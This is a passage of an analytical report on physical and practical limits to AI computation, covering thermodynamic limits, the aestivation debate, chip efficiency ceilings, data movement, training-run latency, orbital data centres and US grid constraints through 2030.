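Sandberg looks for the shell temperature that allows the most erasures per second. He assumes that the shell gets its useful work from the difference between its own temperature and that of space, about 3 K, so a colder shell needs less energy to erase each bit but has less useful work available. The optimum is 6 K, which requires a shell at about 4,500 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. He considers that far too large to be practical. He gives its capacity as 1.2 × 10^50 erasures per second, but his formula yields 3.5 × 10^48. Even at 3 K, the Sun's entire output could power only 1.4 × 10^49 erasures per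 second.

Robert Bradbury proposed several nested shells, which he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. Each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. If each is at half the temperature of its inner neighbour, an ideal engine could turn half of the incoming heat into work. The computers would turn that work back into heat, and the shell would radiate the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts outwards. Three such shells could together use 1.5 times the Sun's output, because they use the same energy more than once.

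At the Landauer limit, though, the extra shells add nothing. With ideal engines, the erasures per second in all the shells add up to

(P / k ln 2) × (1/T_outer − 1/T_Sun)

where P is the Sun's output, T_outer the temperature of the outermost shell and T_Sun that of the Sun's surface. A single ideal shell at T_outer would achieve the same total. Nesting helps only if the computers use much more than the minimum energy, and especially if their energy use per operation does not fall with temperature.

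Nick Bostrom used a figure of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an essay on what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that one star could power 10^42 operations per second, that 10^17 operations per second are enough to run a human mind, and that the local supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars. These numbers give 10^38 simulated lives lost for every century of delay. His estimate for one star is cautious compared with the figures in the table. At the 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule of Nvidia's GB200, the Sun's output would support about 9 × 10^38 operations per second, so Bostrom's figure requires chips about 1,100 times as efficient. At the Landauer limit for 300 K, the same output would allow 130,000 times as many bit erasures per second as the number of operations he assumes.

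Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a very long delay in return for a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction, even though the loss from delay is enormous. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a ten-million-year delay would waste less than 1% of what is available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. This comparison would hardly change if the computing estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand, because the same factor applies to both losses.

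### Waiting for a colder universe

If cold makes computation cheaper, a patient civilisation might do better to wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that this explains the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. They call the waiting aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation. Their argument runs as follows:

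1. Even a reversible computer has to correct errors, so every civilisation must erase some bits.
2. Each erasure costs at least kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the coldest available place to put the heat. Eventually this will be the cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 K.
3. The background cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of 2.7 × 10^-30 K, set by faint radiation from the horizon of an accelerating universe.
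4. A joule saved until then would pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it does now.

On this view, old civilisations spread quickly to secure their resources and then became inactive. The hypothesis also requires that they can defend those resources and prevent their own members from using them early.

Only the slowest of the proposal's examples comes near the full 10^30-fold gain. It runs close to 10^-30 K, where radiating the heat from a single erasure takes about 100 quadrillion years. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, and Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation at that temperature more realistic. Its gain would be about 3 × 10^8, and it would take 5.7 × 10^44 years to use up its supercluster, by which time its protons may have decayed. If it had to finish within 10^33 years, it would produce heat faster and could not get below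 7.6 × 10^-6 K, which would reduce the gain to about 400,000.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object to the second step. A computer can put its entropy into any system that is not yet in equilibrium instead of sending it into the cosmic background, and the present universe is full of such systems. The resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

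They illustrate this with two bodies, one hot and one cold. An engine running between the two can power a machine that moves entropy from the computer's memory into the colder body. The machine can run until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of bits it erases depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start. The temperature of outer space does not affect that number, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

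Waiting does pay once a civilisation has exhausted all such differences and has only the cooling background left to exploit. For a reservoir with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and a background at temperature T, the greatest number of erasures is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Suppose both start at 3 K. If the civilisation waits until the background reaches 0.03 K, the expression in brackets is about 94. If it exploits each tiny temperature difference as soon as it appears, the total is close to zero. But Bennett and colleagues point out that even then, the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a box, let the rest cool, and use the difference between them. It has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach.

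This reply removes most of the reason to aestivate in the present universe, and so most of aestivation's value as an explanation of the Fermi paradox. Both sides use simplified models, however, and Bennett and colleagues doubt that even the smaller incentive would remain under a realistic treatment of cosmology. Their accounting is consistent with the advantage of a cold shell around the Sun, because the same power radiated at 30 K carries away ten times as much entropy as at 300 K.

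### The total for an expanding universe

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how much anyone can ever compute, because distant matter eventually recedes too fast for any signal to return. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine machines that travel outwards at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines can use only matter within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume, and the expansion reduces the returning radiation to an eighth of its energy on average. So 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon reaches home, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules after a correction for the matter in today's universe.

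Dividing this by kT ln 2 at the minimum temperature of 2.7 × 10^-30 K gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that one observer could ever process in the future. By coincidence, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives about 10^120 as the number of operations the universe can have performed since the Big Bang. Krauss and Starkman infer that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot last more than 600 years. At 18 months per doubling, 600 years is 400 doublings, or a factor of 2.6 × 10^120. AI training compute, growing fivefold a year from a run of 10^27 FLOP, would reach 10^120 sooner, in about 133 years.

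Computers might get around the limit if they could avoid almost all dissipation. Krauss and Starkman found a mathematical solution in their earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, that allows infinitely many computations with finite energy, but only under particular assumptions about how the machine could shed its heat.

### How soon growth would reach these limits

Exponential growth would bring AI to the power levels of planet-sized and star-sized computers within a human lifetime. The next table starts from the 30 GW needed by the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 and continues the recent yearly doubling.

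| Power level | Watts | Years from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Present world electricity use, on average | 3.5 × 10^12 | 7 |
| 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^15 | 15 |
| All the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 22 |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 54 |

Heat would cause trouble on Earth well before the 22 years were over. The planet has to radiate the heat people release as well as the energy it absorbs from the Sun. Its effective temperature is about 255 K and rises with the fourth root of the total power radiated. Releasing heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, and releasing 100% would warm it by about 48 °C, before any climate feedbacks. These figures apply to power from nuclear or fossil fuels, or to sunlight beamed down from orbit. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since the ground would have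 absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

These dates are not forecasts, because shortages of money, factories and power plants would almost certainly stop the growth first. To keep doubling every year, the industry would have to build as much capacity each year as in all previous years combined, and after seven years it would need as much electricity as the whole world uses now. The dates are also sensitive to the growth rate. If power use doubled every two years, it would take 44 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs and 107 to match the Sun's output.

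Even on the calculation's extreme assumption, five doublings would bring AI's power use to only 960 GW at the end of 2030, about eight millionths of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The direct heating would be about 0.0005 °C.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies propose to move computing off the planet much earlier, for reasons that have little to do with Earth's heat limit. A satellite can get almost continuous sunlight and doesn't need a grid connection or a local building permit. But no air or water carries heat away from it, so it has to radiate all its waste heat, as a Jupiter brain would.

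At 300 K an ideal surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it emits 919 watts per square metre, and a 1 GW data centre needs about 1.1 km² of panel. Real radiators need somewhat more area because they are not perfect emitters and absorb some heat from the Earth and the Sun. Running the radiators at 350 K reduces the area to about 0.6 km². The solar panels would take up more room, about 2.9 km² for 1 GW if they converted 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

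In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave SpaceX conditional permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project named Starmind. Each satellite would have a solar array producing up to 250 kW and 110 m² of two-sided radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. If 110 m² is the area of one face, the radiators would shed only about 101 kW at 300 K, and would have to run at about 376 K (103 °C) to shed 250 kW. SpaceX would therefore have to use unusually hot radiators or keep average power well below the peak.

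A million satellites at peak power would supply 250 GW, more than eight times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 required. SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one in orbit and until November 2040 to complete the constellation, as Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. Similar projects, including Google's Suncatcher and Blue Origin's Project Sunrise, have multiplied since 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026).

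SpaceX may launch well before its deadline, but it would need 4,000 satellites running at peak power to match a 1 GW site on the ground. It would need 384,000 to provide a tenth of the 960 GW in the doubling example by the end of 2030.

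## The view that chip efficiency will run out first

Silicon chips will stop becoming more efficient long before they approach Landauer's limit, and their progress has already slowed once. A study cited by Ho and colleagues found that operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years since. Engineers used to cut a transistor's power use in proportion to its area each time they shrank it, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says this pattern ended in the late 2000s and the classic fall in cost per transistor ended in the late 2010s.

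If chip efficiency stopped improving, developers could add computation only by finding more power or by using their chips better. How soon efficiency might stop improving depends on where the energy in a chip goes.

### Adding up the energy of one operation

Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy a CMOS chip could use for one 4-bit operation. They consider the energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage.

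The estimate for the transistors multiplies the energy per switch by the number of switches per operation. That number ranges from 30 for a bare multiplier to 3,000, which includes control circuits and assumes that almost everything switches.

The chip must also charge at least one wire for every switch. The energy this takes is the wire's capacitance per unit length, times its length, times the square of the supply voltage. None of the three will be easy to reduce:

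- Capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays the signal, and better insulation could reduce the capacitance at most about fourfold.
- The average wire is about 240 nanometres long, roughly five times the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, so it shortens only as that spacing does.
- Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but the current in the "on" state would then be only about four times that in the "off" state, and correcting the resulting errors would use up the savings.

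Power leakage matters little. An idle chip with as many transistors as the H100 would lose 520 watts with an older type of transistor, but only about a hundredth of a watt with the newer FinFET design.

| Input | Range in Ho and colleagues | Geometric midpoint (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
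| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 pF | 0.63 pF |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

At the midpoints, the transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and obtained a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15. Their figure is lower because in many draws either the transistor energy or the wire energy is far above its midpoint and makes up most of the total.

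To compare this with the H100, they assume that the energy an operation uses grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does. Dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They put the likely range at 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The comparison may understate how much chip efficiency can still improve. On real chips, halving the precision only about doubles the throughput. At that rate, Nvidia's GB200 performs about 4.8 × 10^12 4-bit operations per joule of IT energy, and the estimated ceiling is nearly 1,000 times higher.

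The semiconductor industry's forecasts support a more pessimistic view. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected gate spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, with a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no fall in capacitance. On those figures, the energy needed to charge a wire would fall from 2.4 × 10^-17 joules now to 1.4 × 10^-17 in 2037, a 1.7-fold improvement in about 15 years. Larger gains would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation, which means removing circuits that do no arithmetic. Ho and colleagues think such overhead accounts for roughly a factor of ten in the H100.

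### When the improvement would end

The following table converts the estimates into dates, counting from the H100's release in 2022.

| Total improvement over the H100 | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 12 years (2034) | 15 years (2037) |
| 207-fold | 16 years (2038) | 21 years (2043) |
| 1,000-fold | 21 years (2043) | 27 years (2049) |

Even the earliest date falls after 2030. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips in 2030 would be about 15 times as efficient as the H100. There is about a 5% chance that the ceiling on efficiency is below that level, if the estimate's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the spread that Ho and colleagues report. But progress would probably slow before it stopped, so the trend could weaken some years before these dates.

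The estimate also leaves out the much longer distance that data travels to and from memory, an omission that favours the optimists. It treats the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits as typical of the whole chip.

### How much came from lower precision

Headline figures for chip progress include gains from using shorter numbers, which developers can't repeat for long. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that performance had risen more than 1,000-fold in eight years, between the company's P100 and B100 chips. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that much of this came from shorter numbers. The shortest floating-point format was 16 bits on the P100 and is 4 bits on the B100. If each halving doubled the speed, precision contributed a factor of four, or 19% a year. The remaining factor of about 250 is a gain in speed, and it overstates the gain in efficiency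 because newer chips also draw more power.

The slower efficiency trends exclude most of the gains from lower numerical precision. For example, the 2.7-year doubling time comes partly from comparing chips that all use 32-bit numbers. An end to precision gains would therefore remove an extra source of growth without necessarily changing the trend in the table.

Numerical precision can be halved only twice more below 4 bits, to 2 bits and then 1, and doing so may not be worthwhile. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed some of the most widely used methods in low-precision arithmetic. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recalls that he gave up research on the subject in 2024, partly because it was reaching diminishing returns. He argues that the best formats are already known and in use, so any further change would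 trade memory against speed.

Even the step to 4 bits has sped up training less than chip specifications imply. Nvidia reports that its GB200 system, using 4-bit numbers, trained a large language model up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of chips from the H100's generation using 8-bit numbers. The result comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but the account is Nvidia's own. The GB200's specifications put it at 2.53 times the H100's speed at 8 bits and twice that at 4 bits, which implies a speed-up of about five. One likely reason for the gap is that faster arithmetic also needs data to arrive faster.

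### Why moving data costs more than computing

Ho and colleagues list figures showing that reading from memory takes far more energy than computing. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as more than 500 16-bit operations.

Wires account for the difference. The power a transistor uses falls with the square of its size, but charging a centimetre of wire takes as much energy as it did in 2007, unless the voltage falls. Shrinking transistors therefore reduces the energy needed for arithmetic but hardly changes the energy needed to send data over long distances.

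Chips keep their arithmetic circuits busy by using each piece of data many times before fetching the next. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that an H100 working in 8-bit numbers must perform about 299 multiply-and-add steps for every byte it moves to or from memory, or its arithmetic circuits have to wait. Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) reaches this ratio only if each has at least about 900 rows and columns.

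These figures give a rough limit on how much efficiency could improve if memory did not. At its full rate of 3.35 terabytes per second, the H100's memory traffic would use about 134 of the chip's 700 watts. If engineers eliminated all other energy use but the chip still needed that much traffic, its efficiency could rise only about fivefold. If efficiency improved 40% a year from 2022, it would reach that limit by 2027.

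Training can do better because its matrices are large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give typical dimensions for Falcon-180B, a language model released in 2023. With one byte per number, multiplying matrices of that size would take nearly 1,400 multiply-and-add steps per byte. Memory would then need about 29 watts, and efficiency could rise 24-fold. At 40% a year, that rise would take until about 2031.

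This calculation makes memory a more plausible cause of a slowdown around 2030 than transistors or short wires. But it assumes that the energy needed to read a bit stays the same and that designers find no way to keep more data close to the arithmetic circuits. Designers have strong reasons to work on both reducing that energy and keeping data closer.

### The speed limit on a single training run

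Communication between chips creates another limit, which applies even if energy is unlimited. A language model consists of layers, and each needs the output of the one before. During training, the computers also have to process one batch of text and adjust the parameters before they start on the next. Adding chips makes each stage quicker, but the stages still have to happen in order, and none can take less time than the shortest possible delay in communication between chips.

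Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out the largest run that could finish in a fixed time:

1. A model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens, by a standard rule for making the best use of compute. With b tokens in each batch, that takes 20N/b steps.
2. If the model has L blocks, each step requires 4L matrix multiplications in sequence, two per block on the way forwards and two on the way back.
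3. If each multiplication takes at least a time t, the run lasts at least 80NLt/b.
4. They take b as 4 million tokens, L as 100 and t as 9 microseconds. About half of that delay is the fastest multiplication they could measure on an Nvidia A100, and the rest allows for messages between chips.
5. In three months, the largest possible model then has about 4.4 × 10^14 parameters. The run consists of 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each.
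6. Training compute is about 120N^2 operations, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

No number of chips can exceed this ceiling while the assumptions hold. But the ceiling is sensitive to those assumptions because it depends on the square of b/(Lt) and the square of the run's length. A six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month run.

Runs become inefficient well before they become impossible. Developers can split the work across chips by example, by layer, within a layer or by "expert", a sub-network that handles only some of the tokens. Every split either leaves each chip with smaller matrices or adds messages between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the best combinations of these splits to find the point where chips fell below 80% of the efficiency that one chip achieves alone. The next table gives their results for three-month runs of models without experts.

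| Assumptions | Size of run at which efficiency starts to suffer |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| The same, with all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| All chips linked as fast as those within one server | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both improvements together | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| H100s in servers of eight, with batches growing much faster | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The last row shows how uncertain the limit is. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each step. The baseline assumes that this useful size grows with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root, and using that alone raises the limit by five orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the cube root rather optimistic. They also assume that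 chips never fail, which makes all the results somewhat too favourable.

In 2024, they expected runs to reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years. Recent frontier runs used about 10^26 FLOP. From there, fivefold annual growth would take 3.3 years to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP, in early 2030. A site of about 3 GW, otherwise like the 1 GW example, could complete such a run in 100 days.

Crossing that threshold would raise costs without stopping growth. When the network's capacity is the bottleneck, ten times as many chips still provide about five times the computation. Hardware has also improved since the study's baseline. The GB200 system joins 72 chips in a single fast network, which moves it some way from the first row of the table towards the third. The limit also applies only to chips working in step on one model, so a developer can still run thousands of copies of a finished model in separate places.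 Delays between chips are therefore unlikely to be the limiting factor before 2030, although they could make the largest runs more expensive.

### Dettmers's argument and the replies

Dettmers combined several of these points in an essay of December 2025, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.) He argues that people who expect rapid progress treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it takes place in physical machines:

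1. Useful computation has to bring distant information together as well as process it locally. Smaller transistors make the processing cheaper, but the cost of movement rises with the square of the distance.
2. Memory therefore takes up more and more of each chip. Nvidia could easily build a chip with far more arithmetic, but the memory could not keep it supplied.
3. Performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.
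4. Improvements in how chips work together in a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Steady gains in AI capability need exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to offset that growth, and without them its full cost falls on the developers.

He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week. Together AI, where Fu leads a research team, summarized his main points in *Research POV* (2025). Leading training runs achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak rate, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Models also lag behind hardware, because developers trained the models available in late 2025 on older chips. Dettmers and Fu appeared together in January on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data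 between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused.

Fu is right about utilisation, but improving it is another gain that can happen only once. Raising it from 20% to 40% would double the computation from existing chips, and even reaching 100% would increase computation only fivefold, about one year's growth at the recent rate. Low utilisation may also result partly from the data-movement problem that worries Dettmers.

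One-off features have sustained the trend in chip efficiency for a long time. SemiAnalysis notes that after Dennard scaling ended, improvements came from advanced packaging, stacked chips, new kinds of transistor and specialised designs. None could continue forever, but each arrived in time to replace the last. More are on the way, and Dettmers himself expects better high-bandwidth memory and packaging. He may be right that the supply of such ideas is shrinking, but he offers no measurement showing that it will end in 2026 or 2027. His argument is also about performance per dollar, which high prices can stall while performance per joule keeps rising.

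Even if he is right and chip efficiency stops improving at the end of 2026, computation would grow 16-fold by the end of 2030 if power for frontier training keeps doubling every year. It would grow 61-fold if efficiency also kept rising by 40% a year. The halt would leave developers about 1.3 years behind that faster schedule, and doubling utilisation would recover about eight months of the delay. A complete halt would therefore narrowly meet the one-year standard for mattering, but only if capability slipped as far as compute. It would not end scaling within two years unless the supply of power or money also failed.

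### The brain as evidence

The human brain runs on only about 20 watts. Nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to match it, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. If it would need the 10^17 that Bostrom assumed, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. That is almost exactly the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculate for 4-bit CMOS chips, and about 1,000 times the efficiency of a GB200. If 10^15 is enough, the brain is only about ten times as efficient as the GB200.

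Some sceptics argue that human-level AI would need too much hardware to be practical. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a post on an online forum, considers a case in which every remotely operated robot needs 10,000 high-end chips. At 700 watts per chip, each robot's chips would draw 7 megawatts, the same as 350,000 human brains. The brain proves that no law of physics requires so much power for human-level intelligence, but it gives little guidance on how to make silicon more efficient. It stores and processes information in the same place, in three dimensions and at low speed, whereas most chips separate memory from processing, are largely flat and run fast.

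Dettmers thinks the brain is close to its own limit, because a primate's food supply largely determines how many neurons it can support, and a pregnant woman could not feed two larger brains. These limits on total energy don't show that neurons use it as efficiently as possible. Data centres also have no comparable limit on their energy supply, and the IT power of the 1 GW site would be enough to run about 42 million brains.

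Writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about how close the brain is to the physical limit of energy efficiency. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* answers a critic on this question and argues against the idea that an AI could become vastly more intelligent within days or hours. If evolution has already come close to the limit, even a very capable AI could not quickly design computers far more efficient than the brain. Much of the disagreement is about whether nerve fibres and ordinary wires must use as much energy per unit of distance as they do. The answer matters more for the long run than for 2030, because chips are probably still well below the brain's efficiency and could improve for years even if the brain were at the limit.

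### Chips that work differently

The ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 applies only to today's kind of chip. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible chips, analog chips and chips that compute inside their memory. Their estimate also doesn't cover thermodynamic chips, which use random thermal noise to draw samples from a probability distribution. Any of these could in principle exceed the ceiling, and computing in memory would address the largest problem, data movement.

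Reversible chips face technical and economic obstacles. Designers would have to rework their circuits so that signals arrive at matching times, and the chips save energy only when they run slowly. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2023 and the cost of running it at full power for five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip had the same price and, at a tenth of the speed, used a tenth of the energy per operation, its owner would need ten chips to do the work of one. The owner would spend $270,000 more on hardware to save $2,700 of electricity over five years, or about $430,000 for each kilowatt saved. Building a kilowatt of power plant capacity costs far less.

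Analog and thermodynamic chips need not run slowly, but tests of small prototypes can overstate their efficiency. Measurements of the computing core alone leave out the energy needed to convert signals to and from digital form and to fetch data that doesn't fit on the chip. The relevant measure for AI is the energy a complete system uses to train or run a large model at the same quality as a GPU.

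A new design would also have to compete with GPUs that are themselves improving. If GPUs keep improving by 40% a year, a prototype with a twofold advantage in 2026 will have lost it by the end of 2028. To supply a noticeable share of AI computation by 2030, a manufacturer would need a much larger advantage in a complete system, software that can run existing models, and factory capacity booked within the next year or two. Some of these chips may be used for specialised tasks by then, but they are unlikely to change how much computation frontier developers can get from a gigawatt.

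## The view that electricity will bind before 2030

People who expect electricity to bind before 2030 argue that utilities cannot deliver gigawatts to new sites as quickly as AI developers can buy chips. Maryam Cope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts this most strongly in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, writing that "[p]ower supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how fast new AI computing can come into use. Her "Watt's Law" is a rule of thumb that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, from chips to software. It has much the same form as the identity that links power to training compute, but Cope adds the claim that power is now the scarcest factor.

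In *Build AI in America* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028 and warned that the country was not on track to supply it. But Anthropic thought the government could solve the problem by speeding up permits and grid connections, which would benefit Anthropic as a large buyer of computing.

Other analysts accept only part of the view. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, forecasts that the American grid will run out of spare capacity by 2027, but that developers will then build their own power plants. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, calls electricity the main bottleneck but denies that there is an energy shortage. He says the difficulty is connecting data centres and power plants to the grid.

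### How much power AI may need

Some forecasts give annual energy use in terawatt hours (TWh) and others give power in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt running all year supplies 8.76 TWh. Gartner's estimate of 565 TWh for the world's data centres in 2026 is an average of about 64 GW. That is 49% of its 132 GW figure for their power demand. Grid planners have to prepare for demand closer to the higher figure.

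The next table compares forecasts of capacity. Anthropic collected those from SemiAnalysis, the RAND Corporation and the US Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The forecasts for 2030 come from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI.

| Forecast | What it counts | Place and year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI data centres | US, 2028 | at least 50 GW |
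| SemiAnalysis, early 2024 | Computing equipment for AI, without cooling | US, 2028 | 56 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | All data centres | US, 2028 | 74 to 132 GW |
| RAND | AI data centres | World, 2028 | 117 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI data centres | US, 2030 | more than 50 GW |
| Epoch AI | AI data centres | World, 2030 | more than 100 GW |

With cooling and losses, the 56 GW in the second row would be 67 to 78 GW. At Gartner's ratio of 49%, Berkeley Lab's range would mean about 320 to 570 TWh a year. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) gives the laboratory's forecast as up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, while *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives it as nearly 12% by 2030. The two dates seem to come from different editions of the laboratory's work. The share in 2018 was 1.9%.

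The forecasts for 2030 already look low. EPRI and Epoch AI started from 5 GW of American AI capacity in mid-2025, which implies about 10 GW worldwide if the United States has half. Epoch AI later estimated from chip sales that worldwide capacity was 30 GW at the end of 2025. Starting from 30 GW, capacity would reach about 100 GW in 2030 even if annual growth slowed from 100% to 27%.

SemiAnalysis now expects far more, with Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecasting that American data centres of all kinds will add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. These appear to be yearly additions, and if they grew at a constant percentage rate, they would total about 236 GW over the five years. The firm sells its forecasts to investors and suppliers, and nobody can yet check the figures for the later years.

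A popular comparison of growth rates exaggerates the mismatch between data centres and the grid. Arshad reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power for data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, and American grid capacity 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth in their power use equals about 1% of the whole grid each year, or half of what the grid adds.

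### The largest training run in 2030

A single training run needs its power in one place, or in a few places close together, so it can meet a limit before the industry as a whole does. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast its power as follows:

1. Training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year.
2. Hardware efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year, partly through lower-precision numbers, which reduces the power needed.
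3. Runs become 10 to 20% longer each year, which spreads the same energy over more time. They used to lengthen by 25 to 50% a year, but many now exceed 100 days, and developers want results sooner.
4. Dividing the growth in compute by the other two gives the growth in power. With middling values, 4.2 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.15 is about 2.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI projects that the power needed for the largest training run will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The lower figure matches past growth. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, which needed the most power of any models known when EPRI wrote, at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. A little over four years of growth from that level gives Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030, roughly 3 to 13 times the facility power of the largest AI site now in operation.

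The range describes what developers would want if the trends held. Epoch AI did not model the power supply in detail and doubts that the upper end is feasible by 2030. The third step could also fail, because developers who refuse to make runs longer may accept slower growth in compute instead of finding more power. However, a training run does not have to fit on one site. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronised data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

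In July 2025 Anthropic planned on 2 GW for a single training run in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, whereas EPRI forecast only 1 to 2 GW for 2028. With several American companies competing, Anthropic estimated that frontier training would need a total of 20 to 25 GW by 2028.

### Why a connection takes years

A new data centre depends on a chain of approvals and equipment, and so does any power plant the grid needs to serve it.

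1. **The request.** The developer asks a utility or grid operator for a connection, typically wanting the power within two years. In Texas most large users had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt to enter the first study under new rules, as Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports. For 1 GW that is $50 million.
2. **The study.** Engineers model how the newcomer would change power flows and which lines or substations need upgrades. American power plants that opened in 2025 had first asked for a connection a median of five years earlier, according to Berkeley Lab. In 2005 the median wait was under 20 months.
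3. **Transmission.** If existing lines cannot carry the extra power, somebody has to build new ones. New American lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, partly because state commissions must approve them.
4. **Transformers and circuit breakers.** Manufacturers now take three to four years to deliver the large transformers that power plants need, against about 18 months in the past. Anthropic gives about three years for American makers of transformers and breakers.
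5. **Generation.** Large, efficient gas plants take four to six years from planning to operation in some regions.

These times overlap, so their sum would overstate the total wait. A site beside a strong substation may need no new line. The five-year median is for power plants, not data centres, and includes construction. For data centres, SemiAnalysis describes a common pattern in which a utility promises, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because transformers or breakers will not arrive in time. The utility often pays no penalty.

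Faster studies alone would not solve the problem. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has finished studying about 57 GW of proposed plants and offered or signed connection agreements for them. Yet since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or finance.

### Generation that counts at the peak

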